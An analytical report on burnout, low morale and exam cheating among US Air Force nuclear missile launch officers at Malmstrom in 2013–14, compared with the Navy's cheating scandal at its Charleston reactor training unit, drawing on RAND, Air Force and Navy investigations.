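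Most launch officers were lieutenants or junior captains. Reviewers for the Department of Defense found in 2014 that most officers on a first missile assignment did not expect to stay in the field, which did not have room for everyone who wanted to stay. From 1994 to 2013 the Air Force combined missile and space careers, so a lieutenant could treat the control center as a first step toward working with satellites. According to Lowther, officers told each other, "If you're not in space, you're not in the race." After the Air Force separated the two careers, the space field could not take everyone who had to leave missiles, and openings in other fields changed from year to year. Lieutenants faced this uncertainty before they started training.

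### Prestige, monotony, overload and burnout

Complaints about missile duty often merge low prestige, monotony, overload and burnout. A job has low prestige when other people in the service, including those who decide promotions, think less of it than of other jobs. It is monotonous when it has too little variety to hold a capable person's attention. A unit is overloaded when its work demands more time or people than it has. Burnout is a condition of the worker, and Fox News' *A summary of highlights from RAND survey* defines it as a mix of exhaustion, cynicism and feelings of ineffectiveness.

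Low prestige, heavy workload and boredom need different remedies. A medal may raise the standing of missile duty but won't reduce the workload. Extra officers would reduce the number of alerts each person serves, but the hours underground would be just as dull.

Launch officers were overworked partly because of how the Air Force calculated staffing. A 2012 study assumed that 4.9 percent of them would be unavailable because of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). A year earlier, the Defense Science Board had reported that it was not unusual for 10 percent of the workforce to be suspended. If 10 percent of launch officers were suspended, a force staffed on the study's assumption to keep 340 on duty would have been about 20 short. When someone was suspended at short notice, a colleague had to come in on a day off.

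This gave people a reason not to report their own problems. One participant told Hardison and colleagues about a coworker who put off seeing a doctor for abdominal pain because the visit would mean suspension, and the condition was life-threatening. Participants insisted that nobody was coming to work unable to do the job, but they were not impartial.

### What the RAND study measured

Hardison and colleagues worked for RAND, a research organization that does studies for the Air Force. Major General Michael Carey, the missile force commander who later lost his post over the trip to Russia, asked for help in November 2012 because of signs of stress and misconduct. The public learned of the study in November 2013, when the Associated Press's *Study* (2013) reported on a draft.

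The researchers had 90 days and held 30 focus groups across the three missile bases, with 112 service members and 15 spouses. Only 13 participants were launch officers. The service members answered a ten-item burnout questionnaire and a single question about stress, both scored from 1 to 7. An average of 4 or more on the questionnaire indicates burnout. They also rated statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows average scores for five of the nine military groups.

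| Group | People | Stress (1–7) | Burnout (1–7) | Often bored (1–5) | Often overwhelmed (1–5) | Enjoys the job (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | 13 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Junior guards | 20 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Chefs at missile sites | 5–6 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Maintenance team chiefs | 8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Security lieutenants | 11 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

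Launch officers, junior guards and chefs had the same burnout score, but apparently for different reasons. The guards were mainly bored. The chefs, who cooked alone at a site for about four days at a time, were overwhelmed and not bored at all. The maintenance team chiefs found their work stressful but enjoyed it, and they showed little burnout.

Monotony alone is a poor explanation for launch officers' burnout. They reported the most stress of any group, but their scores for boredom and overload were only a little above the neutral 3. They felt more strongly about status and equipment. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much various changes would improve things, they gave better equipment 4.7, and recognition from the rest of the Air Force and chances of advancement 4.5 each. In written comments, 12 of the 13 complained about leadership or culture and 11 about staffing.

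The burnout score itself is fragile. Thirteen people were under 4 percent of the officers needed for a full schedule. Suppose their individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, an invented but plausible figure. Even for a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be

4.4 ± 2.18 × (1.2/√13) ≈ 3.7 to 5.1,

which includes averages below the threshold for burnout. The sample was not random either. Participants were volunteers, and at F. E. Warren the invitations went out one day before the sessions. Unhappy officers may have been keener to come, or the most exhausted may have stayed at home. The researchers also gave the questionnaire to nobody outside the missile force, so the study cannot show whether launch officers were more burned out than, say, junior officers in aircraft maintenance.

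A spokesman for Global Strike Command called the study useful but said it had to be read alongside surveys with more than 3,500 participants, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *missileer burnout*. The point about sample size was fair, but Hardison and colleagues had also looked at recent results from the Air Force's own climate and culture surveys, and some aspects of morale in the missile force were below the Air Force average there too. The evidence for low morale is therefore stronger than the evidence for burnout.

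Despite low morale, the researchers found a very strong work ethic and thought that the overwhelming majority of participants cared about the mission. They cited general research that links stress to mistakes and misconduct, but did not test whether stressed launch officers made more errors.

### Courts-martial and other misconduct

The draft also contained figures on misconduct. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout?*, the per-person rate of courts-martial in the missile force was 129 percent higher than in the Air Force as a whole in 2011 and 145 percent higher in 2012. Some rates of domestic violence and reported sexual assault were also higher.

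These figures cover everyone in the missile force, including thousands of young guards and maintenance workers, and Minot's also include people outside it, so they are weak evidence about launch officers in particular. The number of cases was also small. The court-martial rate never exceeded 8 per 1,000 people in a year at any missile base, which at Malmstrom would have meant about 26 cases at most. A single case with several defendants can change such a rate considerably, and Hardison and colleagues noted that investigators had broken up a large synthetic drug ring at one of the bases.

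The researchers offered three broader explanations. The missile force had many people in their first term of service, and younger people get into more trouble. Its commanders may have punished offenses that commanders elsewhere let pass. Finally, stress and dissatisfaction may have led to more misconduct. The researchers had time to look into only the last explanation, and they recommended a statistical analysis that controlled for age and other differences. They also thought even average rates would be a concern, because the PRP is supposed to screen out unreliable people.

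The command's spokesman replied that the rates were falling, and that minor, non-judicial punishments were less common in the missile force than in the Air Force as a whole in 2013. If so, either behavior improved quickly or the earlier figures partly reflected a few bad cases and strict commanders. Neither fits well with the view that the misconduct was a sign of long, steady decay.

### Doing well in order to leave

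Ambitious launch officers had a strong reason to excel, because it could reduce their time on alert. Reviewers for the Department of Defense found that becoming an instructor cut an officer's alerts from eight a month to two. Officers also believed that spending as little time as possible on crew duty gave them a better chance of a career in missiles, and the reviewers thought considerable evidence supported this belief.

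Pilots had the opposite incentive because flying time counted toward promotion. A B-52 co-pilot needed 600 flying hours and at least 60 flights in the B-52 to become an aircraft commander. To become an instructor, a pilot needed 1,200 hours, including 500 in command of a B-52. The reviewers wanted time on alert to count in a similar way in missile careers.

Suppose two launch officers each serve three years. One does eight alerts a month throughout, for a total of 288. The other, whom the wing considers more capable, becomes an instructor after a year and does 96 alerts in the first year and a total of 48 over the next two, for a total of 144. The officer who teaches newcomers therefore ends up with half as much alert experience as the other.

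Wings chose their best launch officers as instructors, a reasonable practice that flying schools also follow. But everyone could see that the job was a reward because it got officers out of the control center. Wings relied heavily on monthly test scores to identify the best officers, which gave officers a motive to cheat.

Some participants in the RAND study described the reverse problem, saying that good workers had to stay in the missile field to cover shortages while people who misbehaved got transfers. One knew of three people the Air Force had transferred right after punishing them. These complaints came from across the missile force, and most guards and chefs had no equivalent of the instructor's job to aim for. Both accounts suggest that people wanted to get out of the missile field.

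### The warning signs of 2013

In April 2013, after a poor inspection result, Minot's missile wing judged 19 launch crew members temporarily unfit for duty and sent them for weeks of retraining. In an internal email, the wing's deputy commander of operations complained of "rot" in the force. The wing later removed the officer in charge of crew training, according to the Daily Herald's *Reported troubles in the nuclear force*.

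In August 2013, Malmstrom's missile wing failed a safety and security inspection. Nine days later, the officer in charge of its security forces lost his post. Global Security Newswire (2013) also reported that four launch officers had faced discipline because crews twice left underground blast doors open.

The Minot case is the most informative about launch officers because it involved a large group and someone senior thought the problem was attitude. But "rot" was one frustrated officer's word, and taking 19 people off duty may also show that leaders were enforcing standards. At Malmstrom, the choice of whom to remove suggests that the main failure was among the guards. The blast door incidents clearly breached procedure, but four officers are too few to show a trend.

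Taking 19 officers off alert duty at Minot may also have added to the overload. The base's 15 control centers needed 900 officer-shifts in a 30-day month, or about 113 officers at eight alerts each. If Minot had only just enough officers, losing 19 would have left the others with between nine and ten alerts each until their colleagues returned, unless instructors or crews from other bases filled the gap. In a force without spare people, any large disciplinary action adds work for officers who did nothing wrong.

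### The comparison with Strategic Air Command

SAC's missile crews also spent long shifts underground and faced surprise inspections. If their job was as dull and stressful as that of later crews, dullness and stress cannot explain why the force got worse.

Some evidence supports this objection. In the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then head of Global Strike Command, said the missile mission was "largely unchanged" since crews first went on alert in 1959. Richard Brown, a launch officer from 1973 to 1977, commented under Lowther's article that crews in his day spoke of "Management By Fear", and that nothing he had read convinced him this had changed. But he did recall getting new vehicles every two years.

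Lowther accepts that it was always hard to persuade young officers that missile duty mattered. In his view, three things had changed:

- **Purpose.** SAC crews had an obvious enemy. After 1991, launch officers stayed underground while other airmen fought in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan, and presidents described terrorism as the main threat.
- **Staff.** Repeated cuts removed many of the mid-level officers who had guided lieutenants. The force has to be on alert every hour of the year, so squadrons could not do less work when they lost people.
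- **Money.** Vehicles and control centers aged without adequate repairs or replacements.

Wilson also said that the shortage of mid-level officers had opened a gap between squadron leaders and their crews. A lieutenant who was unsure about a procedure or unhappy with the job had fewer officers to talk to who ranked between him and the commander.

The documented cuts and aging equipment are good evidence that conditions got worse, but the evidence that morale fell is weaker, because much of the account of SAC rests on what people remembered decades later and RAND measured burnout only once. Hardison and colleagues could not tell whether the demand for individual perfection began with the incidents of 2007 and 2008 or had persisted for decades.

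Still, the comparison helps separate the possible causes. The work was monotonous from the start, so monotony is unlikely to explain a decline after SAC. Low prestige and overload are better candidates because careers, staffing and equipment did change. If Brown's memory is typical, officers may have feared making mistakes since the missile force began, so restoring SAC's staffing and status might not have removed that fear.

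## Tests that decide careers and the cheating at Malmstrom

Launch officers' fear of making a mistake centered on written tests. They took three a month, each with about 30 questions, on handling codes, operating the missiles, and emergency war orders, the messages that would direct them to target and launch. The passing score was 90 percent, and anyone who scored lower came off alert for retraining. Yet many officers believed they needed 100 percent, and at Malmstrom dozens cheated.

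A qualifying test shows whether someone knows enough to do a job. How far they score above the pass mark doesn't matter, and if training is good, nearly everyone passes. A test meant to rank people needs questions hard enough to spread them out, so one test can't easily do both. When well-trained people take a 30-question qualifying test, the excellent and the merely competent may differ by a single question, or 3.3 percentage points.

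### How the monthly tests became a ranking

Lieutenant General James Holmes, second in command of the Air Force's training organization, led the command-directed investigation, an administrative inquiry into the cheating. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) summarized its findings. The monthly tests were officially meant only to keep crew members' knowledge current, since a separate evaluation qualified them for 12 months, but leaders and crews treated each test as a new certification.

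Commanders also had few other ways to compare people. When an alert goes well, nothing visible happens, and every crew has followed the same checklists. Test scores gave commanders a number to compare, and Time reported that some tests were scored to two decimal places. Commanders also wanted high averages as a sign that their units were ready for outside inspectors. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said commanders were using scores as "a top differentiator, if not the sole differentiator" for promotion, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

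The following example shows how much harder this made the test. Suppose that an officer answers each question correctly 99 percent of the time, that errors are independent, and that there is one 30-question test a month. The 99 percent is invented. The officer passes with up to three wrong answers, so the chance of passing one test is

0.99³⁰ + (30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹) + (435 × 0.01² × 0.99²⁸) + (4,060 × 0.01³ × 0.99²⁷) ≈ 0.9998.

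The chance of passing all twelve tests in a year is about 99.7 percent. But the chance of a perfect score on all twelve is

0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.027,

or under 3 percent. With the three tests a month that launch officers really took, it falls to about 1 in 52,000.

Suppose a colleague looks over the answers before the officer hands them in, and catches nine errors out of ten. With one test a month, the chance of a perfect year rises from under 3 percent to about 70 percent (0.999³⁶⁰). The chance of passing every test, already close to certain, barely changes. This help is therefore very valuable on a test that ranks officers, but almost worthless on one that only qualifies them. Honest officers will usually look worse than equally knowledgeable colleagues who accept help.

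### Did anyone cheat to pass?

Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, told reporters that none of the officers needed the answers to pass. Lowther, who was on Holmes's team, wrote that none had cheated to pass.

The best evidence that few officers needed to cheat to pass is a surprise test the Air Force gave the whole missile force in January 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, 472 officers took it and 95.6 percent passed, in line with past averages. If many had been passing only because they cheated, the pass rate should have dropped.

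But the same figure suggests that failing was a real possibility. If 4.4 percent of officers fail each test and everyone takes 36 tests a year, the average officer fails one or two a year. The 99 percent in the example was also probably too high. If all officers were equally good and the surprise test had 30 questions, a pass rate of 95.6 percent would mean they answered about 95.5 percent of questions correctly. They would then get a perfect score on only one test in four.

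Edward Warren, a launch officer at F. E. Warren from 2009 to 2013, said in NPR's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* that as a crew commander he had made sure junior officers "didn't fail", and that he had received similar help when he was new. He said cheating was especially common among newcomers, who found the test on emergency war orders very complex. Perfect scores were probably the main motive at Malmstrom, as Wilson and Lowther say, but some officers there were probably also worried about failing.

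### What investigators found on the phones

The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident. In August 2013 its Office of Special Investigations began a criminal investigation into drug use and dealing. The phones of two young officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California contained messages to or from 11 officers at six other bases, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Two of the 11 were launch officers at Malmstrom. Investigators examined phones there and found test material.

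The first public account, on 15 January 2014, was that one officer had sent answers to 16 others in August and September 2013, and that 17 more had admitted knowing about it (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*). By the U.S. Air Force briefing of 27 March, further analysis of the phones had shown potential cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

Wilson said four officers had been at the center of the cheating. Investigators called them "the librarians" (Burns 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*). Holmes's team never interviewed them, because all four had hired lawyers at the start. One text message included a photograph of a classified test answer. Ten officers had sent or received a classified answer without safeguards, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*.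 Wilson gave no further details but said the leak had never endangered the nuclear force.

Three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. Wilson said that without them the incident would probably never have happened, and that if they had served at another base, he might have been talking about that base instead.

Holmes's own figures make this hard to accept. He upheld allegations against 79 officers, and Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists what they had done:

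| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test material | 30 |
| Sent and received it | 28 |
| Asked for it and got it | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent it | 4 |
| Asked for it and did not get it | 3 |

Thirty-two officers sent test material to others. Probably no more than one of them was a "librarian", because the criminal investigators had kept the cases of the other three librarians. The four may well have made the exchange faster and larger, but their role can't explain why so many colleagues joined in.

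In January the Air Force suspected only about 40 people of cheating and thought the rest had merely known about it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*. But the table shows that only five of the 79 had merely known. Some of the 30 who received material may not have asked for it or used it, and they varied widely in how often they took part.

### Why some accounts say 79 and others 100

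The total grew as the investigation went on, and officials counted different groups:

| Date (2014) | Number implicated | What happened to the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 34 | The Air Force took all 34 off missile duty |
| 30 January | 92 | The Air Force took all 92 off missile duty |
| 26 February, Holmes's report | 98 | Holmes reviewed 88 and substantiated 79; criminal investigators kept 10 |
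| 27 March, Air Force briefing | 100 | Commanders had 91, including 9 officers cleared; criminal investigators kept 9 |

The last two rows are consistent if two more people came under suspicion after Holmes finished and the criminal investigators passed one of their cases to commanders. The commanders' total would then rise from 88 to 91. With the same nine officers cleared, 82 would face discipline, the number Burns reported.

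Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*, so Holmes upheld allegations against more than two in five. Wilson instead compared the number with the 25,000 people in Global Strike Command and said 99.5 percent of them did their jobs with excellence. Most of the 25,000 never took these tests, so his comparison is a poor measure of how common cheating was among those who did.

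### The punishments

Colonel Robert Stanley, who commanded Malmstrom's missile wing, resigned on the day of the briefing. The Air Force had nominated him for promotion to brigadier general just before the scandal broke. Major General Jack Weinstein, the commander of the missile force, removed nine officers below him:

- the commander and deputy commander of the operations group, which oversaw the launch crews
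- the commanders of all three missile squadrons and of the support squadron that ran the tests
- the directors of operations of two of those squadrons
- the officer in charge of the group's standards and evaluations

None of the nine had taken part in the cheating. They went to staff jobs, some with letters of admonishment or reprimand, and Wilson said they could continue to serve. No general lost a post over the affair.

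Reporters asked Wilson whether he was punishing the nine for failing to notice the cheating or for creating the pressure behind it. He said they had failed to supervise their crews. Because he had also just criticized leaders across the missile force for micromanaging, he explained that a commander should know what is going on in a squadron without directing everyone's actions. Holmes's findings on the tests support this distinction. Leaders cared a great deal about the scores but rarely came to the test room, because they thought they would be disruptive.

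The launch officers faced possible penalties ranging from a letter of counseling to a court-martial. A year later, Lowther reported that 16 had received nonjudicial punishment, which included a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others had received milder administrative action, one had left the service before any action, and four cases were still open. These figures exclude the cases that the criminal investigators kept.

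Stanley blamed the "extraordinarily selfish actions" of the officers involved. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he also complained that no airman had told a superior. James said at the briefing that one person speaking up could have changed everything. This is true, but reporting would have meant accusing close colleagues, and many crew members believed their leaders already knew.

### Help that leaders tolerated

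Holmes found that leaders sent young officers conflicting messages by pressing for very high scores "while tacitly condoning" crew commanders and test supervisors who took care of junior colleagues. He wrote that this "blurs the line between acceptable help and unacceptable cheating".

The line between helping and cheating was easy to blur because crews work in pairs. A commander on duty underground is supposed to point out an error that a deputy is about to make, but doing so during a classroom test defeats the purpose of finding out what the deputy knows. Deputies also took the same tests as their commanders, who needed to know more, which put extra pressure on commanders to help. According to Fujii-Takamoto, Holmes found that the missile force and Global Strike Command had never set out clear rules on academic integrity.

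Former officers told NPR that a senior officer might glance at a newcomer's answers and suggest another look at question 5, and that others looked over a colleague's shoulder or hid answers in a flight suit. The senior officer's hint could pass for mentoring. This blurred line between mentoring and cheating helps explain how officers got used to sharing answers, but it does not excuse the worst of what the investigators found. Anyone who photographed a classified answer and texted it from a personal phone would have known it was wrong, even without a clearer rule.

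Senior officers took the tests together before everyone else to check that the questions were fair. Crew members who saw this thought their leaders were helping one another too.

How much squadron leaders knew is less clear. The Associated Press reported that 60.2 percent of those surveyed agreed at least partly that their squadron leaders knew of improper behavior, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer. One officer said that cheating had gone on for years and that leaders pretended it was not happening. Holmes concluded that no commander had known about the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom. The survey responses and Holmes's conclusion could both be true, because a squadron commander might know that crew commanders gave hints without knowing about the text messages. Respondents also had a reason to shift blame upward, because the scandal was already public when they answered.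 But many squadron leaders had been launch officers themselves, so they should have known what kinds of help to look for.

### Was it only Malmstrom?

Wilson said investigators had found no evidence of cheating at Minot or F. E. Warren. To check for it, Holmes visited both bases and questioned leaders and focus groups. Wilson also asked every launch officer to report any knowledge of shared test material as "potentially disqualifying information", a category from the Personnel Reliability Program. Nobody outside Malmstrom reported any.

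Officers had strong reasons to keep quiet. The Air Force had just taken 92 people at Malmstrom off duty, some only for knowing about the cheating and failing to report it. Even at Malmstrom, where officers knew that investigators had phone evidence, only 17 admitted knowledge when the Air Force first approached the crews, though the total implicated later reached 100. Some people confess when asked, so the silence at the other bases is weak evidence that cheating was less common there, but it doesn't rule out cheating.

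Phone evidence could have settled the question, but investigators did not search phones at the other bases for test material. Wilson said they would have followed any lead from a Malmstrom phone to another base, and that everybody has rights. But according to Fujii-Takamoto, people at Malmstrom wrote the base's own tests. If the other wings did the same, Malmstrom's answers would have been useless to them, and a separate ring at Minot would have left no evidence on a Malmstrom phone.

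Holmes's findings also suggest that cheating extended beyond Malmstrom. He found that attitudes toward testing were similar at the other bases, and that instructors at Vandenberg in California, where all launch officers train, had "conditioned" some students to expect help with tests at their first base. Instructors would be unlikely to say this if help were available at only one of the three bases. Malmstrom's officers expressed significantly less confidence in the integrity of their tests than officers elsewhere, but they answered after the scandal broke there and may have been more willing to admit problems.

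NPR reached eight former officers, who had served over several decades, and all but one admitted some form of cheating. Warren said that before he reached his first base, an instructor told him cheating went on in the missile force. A crew member who left in 2010 told Time that cheating was "pervasive". Bruce Blair, a launch officer at Malmstrom in the early 1970s, told PBS NewsHour that all of the hundreds of launch officers he had known had cribbed at some point, and that only the texting was new.

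These witnesses are not a random sample. Officers who never cheated may have had less reason to talk to a reporter, and Blair campaigned to abolish the Minuteman force. Few of the accounts include details anyone could check. But most of the witnesses admitted to their own misconduct with little to gain, and their stories agree with one another and with what Holmes heard about Vandenberg. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, added that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived.

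Officers at other bases therefore very likely helped one another on tests too, and were doing it long before 2011. But there is no comparable evidence of another network as large as Malmstrom's. If Blair is right about the 1970s, cheating was already common under Strategic Air Command, so the Malmstrom case is poor evidence that honesty declined after the command closed in 1992.

### From scores to pass or fail

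The Air Force quickly changed the monthly tests to pass or fail. The pass mark stayed at 90 percent, but units would no longer keep scores. The tests again served only to qualify officers, which removed most of the benefit of cheating for those who could already pass, but not for those who were afraid of failing.

Wilson also planned to copy the way the Air Force evaluates pilots. Every 17 months, a launch officer would take one open-book and one closed-book test, handle emergencies in a simulator, and then work a real alert with an evaluator watching. By early 2015, according to Lowther, an extra simulator session had replaced the monthly tests, and crews could make mistakes in it without losing their qualification.

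Commanders still had to choose whom to promote. NPR's *To stop cheating nuclear officers ditch the grades* (2014) reported that performance in the simulator and an officer's reputation among colleagues would count for more in promotions. If commanders base promotions on the practice sessions, officers will again have a reason to hide their weaknesses, although weaknesses are harder to hide in front of an instructor than on a written test.

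## Cheating in the Navy's reactor training at Charleston

The launch officers at Malmstrom cheated in a force with low prestige, aging equipment and unclear ownership of its mission, so it is hard to tell how far the tests themselves were to blame. The Navy's reactor program is a useful comparison because it had a senior owner, high technical standing and a claimed record of more than 55 years of safe operation. In early 2014, many people in the Pentagon were discussing the Navy as a model for reforming the Air Force, according to Breaking Defense's *Nuclear Cheating Scandal Hits Navy; Not Like Air Force’s, Say Admirals* (2014). Then, less than three weeks after the Air Force disclosed the Malmstrom case, the Navy announced that some of its reactor instructors had cheated too.

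### The training unit and its exam

Students at the Nuclear Power Training Unit in Charleston spend six months in classrooms and six months working with real reactors aboard two converted submarines. Admiral John Richardson, the director of the reactor program, described the unit at a briefing on 4 February 2014 (Department of Defense, 2014). Teams of 11 operate the reactors around the clock, in five shifts.

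The instructors are experienced enlisted sailors who have already qualified twice, first as students and then aboard a ship. At Charleston they must qualify again on the training reactor. The cheating involved one of the 11 positions, the engineering watch supervisor. Candidates had to pass a written exam on reactor operation, an oral exam before a panel of three, and a practical exam in which they stood a supervised watch. Instructors shared answers to the written exam with one another, and Richardson saw no sign that students had received any.

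### A stolen file and an exam that hardly changed

Sometime before 2007, someone took a master file of the exams from a Navy computer. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the file contained all 600 answers to the five versions of the exam. Instructors called the copies the "Pencil Files" and shared them through personal email, compact disks and thumb drives. They also passed on a "Pencil Number" that identified the version a candidate should expect. If the versions were equally long, a candidate with the number had to learn only 120 answers instead of 600.

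Navy rules required staff to change the questions frequently, but the questions had hardly changed since 2004. Staff also used the five versions in a predictable order. A file stolen before 2007 was therefore still useful in 2014. This looks similar to the drift at Minot.

The private emails were hard to detect, but an inspector could have found the repeated questions by comparing exams from different years. Richardson already had his own representatives at Charleston, and outside examiners also evaluated the instructors on watch. When the cheating came to light, the Navy's inspector general had been reviewing the program's training and exams for about four months.

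Richardson said there was "never any question" that the reactors were operating safely, and he pointed to the oral and practical exams. His argument is partly reasonable, because an instructor who knew only a list of answers would probably have struggled in front of three examiners and on a real reactor. But if people who cheated on the written exam regularly passed the other two, either they already knew the material or those exams did not test it. If they knew it, that is reassuring about safety, though it makes the written exam look less useful. If the other exams did not test it, the program had fewer independent checks than it appeared to have.

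### Why a sailor finally reported it

On 2 February 2014 a sailor at Charleston told his superiors about the cheating. At the briefing two days later, Richardson linked the sailor's report to the program's "steady drum-beat" about integrity. Breaking Defense noted the implied contrast with the Air Force, which had discovered its own cheating by accident.

The Navy's investigators later found that the sailor spoke up mainly because of news coverage of Malmstrom, which made him more worried about being caught. This worry outweighed his peers' influence. According to *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014), he had hesitated because he thought the cheating was so widespread. Investigators established that 32 people on the training ship had known about it, and seven of them said they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions. The sailor's training may still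 have helped him decide, but years of the same training had not led the others to speak up.

A reporter asked the admirals why cheating was coming to light across the military then, and Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the chief of naval operations, said he did not know. Investigators found that the exposure of cheating at Malmstrom led to the exposure of cheating at Charleston, which partly explains the timing. The timing is therefore poor evidence that honesty had suddenly declined. The Charleston cheating had begun by 2007, more than four years before the earliest messages that investigators found at Malmstrom.

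### How many sailors took part

The official count grew as it had at Malmstrom. Richardson first gave a rough figure of fewer than 20, and Garamone (2014), in *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*, then reported that the Navy was investigating about 30 of 150 watch-standers. By August the Navy had implicated 78 sailors. It had reached these results:

| Outcome by August 2014 | Sailors |
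|---|---|
| Expelled from the program and facing discharge from the Navy | 34 |
| Punished, with the punishment suspended | 2 |
| Still under criminal investigation as suspected ringleaders | 10 |
| Exonerated | 32 |

At most 46 of the 78 cheated, since the others were exonerated, although Courthouse News reported that all 78 had. Burns puts the number of instructors at about 300, but 46 out of 300 is not a meaningful rate because the cases covered at least seven years and instructors came and went. The early figure of 30 out of 150 is a better guide to how common cheating was at one time, though it counted suspects. It suggests a rate of up to one in five, compared with more than two in five at Malmstrom.

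Some of the evidence may have been weak. Calcagni Law's *Administrative Separation Action for Navy Petty Officer* describes a client whom an admiral found guilty based on statements from two former colleagues, both of whom had changed their accounts. A three-member board later decided unanimously that the Navy had not proved its case, and he stayed in the service. The firm is describing its own success, and one case cannot show how reliable the evidence was in the others.

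### Earlier cheating on submarines

Richardson told reporters that the last comparable incident had been in 2010, aboard the attack submarine USS Memphis. Sailors there had received answers by email, taken exams without a proctor and openly asked officers for answer keys. The Navy fired the submarine's commander and removed about a tenth of the crew, according to Fox News' *AP Enterprise exam cheating scandal hits Navy sub*. Officials called it a rare lapse, but former officers said answer keys and hints were not unusual on other submarines, because commanders competing to look proficient had made the exams too hard and too remote from the work.

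Another warning came from a former USS Hartford officer in *The Culture Problem Surfaces from the Deep* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2010). He wrote that he had needed five attempts to pass a basic qualification exam, and that senior crew members had falsified his scores without his knowledge to avoid attention from headquarters.

Admiral Donald, who still ran the reactor program, knew that cheating persisted. In September 2010 he wrote to the chief of naval operations about allegations in a book by Christopher Brownfield, who had served on the Hartford. "I wish I could tell you that we solved the problem," he wrote, according to HeraldNet's *Navy dismisses nuclear-training cheating claims*. Two years earlier, he had criticized the Air Force's weak self-assessment while instructors on one of his own training ships were already sharing exam answers. His findings about the missile force still stand,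 but the cheating shows how little even a director who cared about self-assessment could see of his own program.

A sailor punished over the Memphis cheating complained that many others had got away with the same thing. Investigators for the Atlantic submarine force looked into his claim, and in December 2011 their commander recommended closing the case as unsubstantiated. By then the Charleston file had been circulating for at least four years. Brownfield said that nobody from the Navy had contacted him about his allegations. He also thought investigators could have missed cheating that took the form of hints, which people might not have regarded as cheating.

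### The reviewers' comparison with Malmstrom

At the February briefing, Richardson denied that Charleston had the same problem as Malmstrom. He said the need to pass exams in order to advance was "not really a dimension of our program" and that sailors did not feel the same pressure for high scores as launch officers.

The independent reviewers for the Department of Defense disagreed four months later. Retired Air Force General Larry Welch and retired Navy Admiral John Harvey led the review, according to *A New Nuclear Cheating Scandal Surfaces Within the Navy* (Jacobson, 2014). The reviewers found that the two cases had "remarkably common characteristics" because in both places a test meant to measure competence had come to decide careers.

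The exam mattered because sailors in the nuclear force needed an advanced watch qualification of this kind to become chief petty officers, a senior enlisted rank. Many sought the Charleston posting to earn it. They moved their families there, and some bought homes. They routinely worked 12-hour days and then studied for the exam in their own time.

Richardson was partly right. Launch officers wanted perfect scores, whereas the main reward at Charleston came from qualifying. But he was wrong that the exam had little to do with advancement. The Air Force's switch to pass-fail grading would have done little at Charleston, where the career reward depended on passing.

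The reviewers also criticized the content of Navy exams. Sailors of all ranks told them that qualification tests contained obscure questions and required memorizing procedures and checklists. Operators should not work from memory at a reactor, so the exams rewarded a skill that operators were discouraged from using on the job. The reviewers thought that people cared less about taking a test honestly when it mattered greatly to their careers but had doubtful value for their work.

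Sailors also believed that staff made exams harder when too many people passed, because outside examiners might otherwise conclude that the program lacked rigor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 sailors take an exam and staff adjust the questions until ten fail. If everyone is honest, each sailor has on average a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If 40 have the answers in advance and all pass, the ten who fail must come from the other 60, whose average chance of failing rises to 1 in 6. Honest sailors cannot reduce the number of failures by studying harder, because staff would adjust the questions until ten failed again.

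This mechanism probably does not explain the Charleston ring. The reviewers described it as a problem elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear work and in the Air Force, and the Charleston questions had barely changed in ten years. The mechanism fits the former submariners' complaints better. At Charleston, the long hours and the exam's effect on promotion are more plausible sources of pressure.

### What the Navy investigated

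Rear Admiral Kenneth Perry led the Navy's investigation. He completed it in March, and the Navy released the report in August. Investigators conducted more than 950 interviews with over 800 people. They reconstructed how the file circulated and found no evidence of espionage, but never learned who had taken it. Of four people they thought might know, three denied taking part in the scheme and the fourth asked for a lawyer.

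The independent reviewers thought this work was too narrow. Perry's team had established what the accused did but had not tried to find out whether the wider organization, its culture or its leaders had contributed. The reviewers considered the Air Force's investigation of Malmstrom more useful because it had examined these questions. They asked the Navy's leaders to get a detailed report from Richardson on the organizational causes of cheating at Charleston and elsewhere in the fleet.

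The criticism is mostly fair. Perry's team did write that, besides better exam security, the Navy needed "measures to discourage the motivation to cheat". But recognizing a motive is different from asking who created it, and the investigators decided that commanders were not directly at fault. Richardson gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams, while the Air Force removed nine officers at Malmstrom who had not cheated.

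Richardson was already investigating the wider causes when the reviewers reported in June. When he endorsed Perry's findings, he promised that the program would evaluate itself thoroughly, establish root causes and hold responsible officials to account. He met each of the accused. Many told him that they had seen little risk of getting caught and were under great stress from the work. They had an obvious reason to blame their working conditions, but the reviewers' account of 12-hour days supports what they said about stress.

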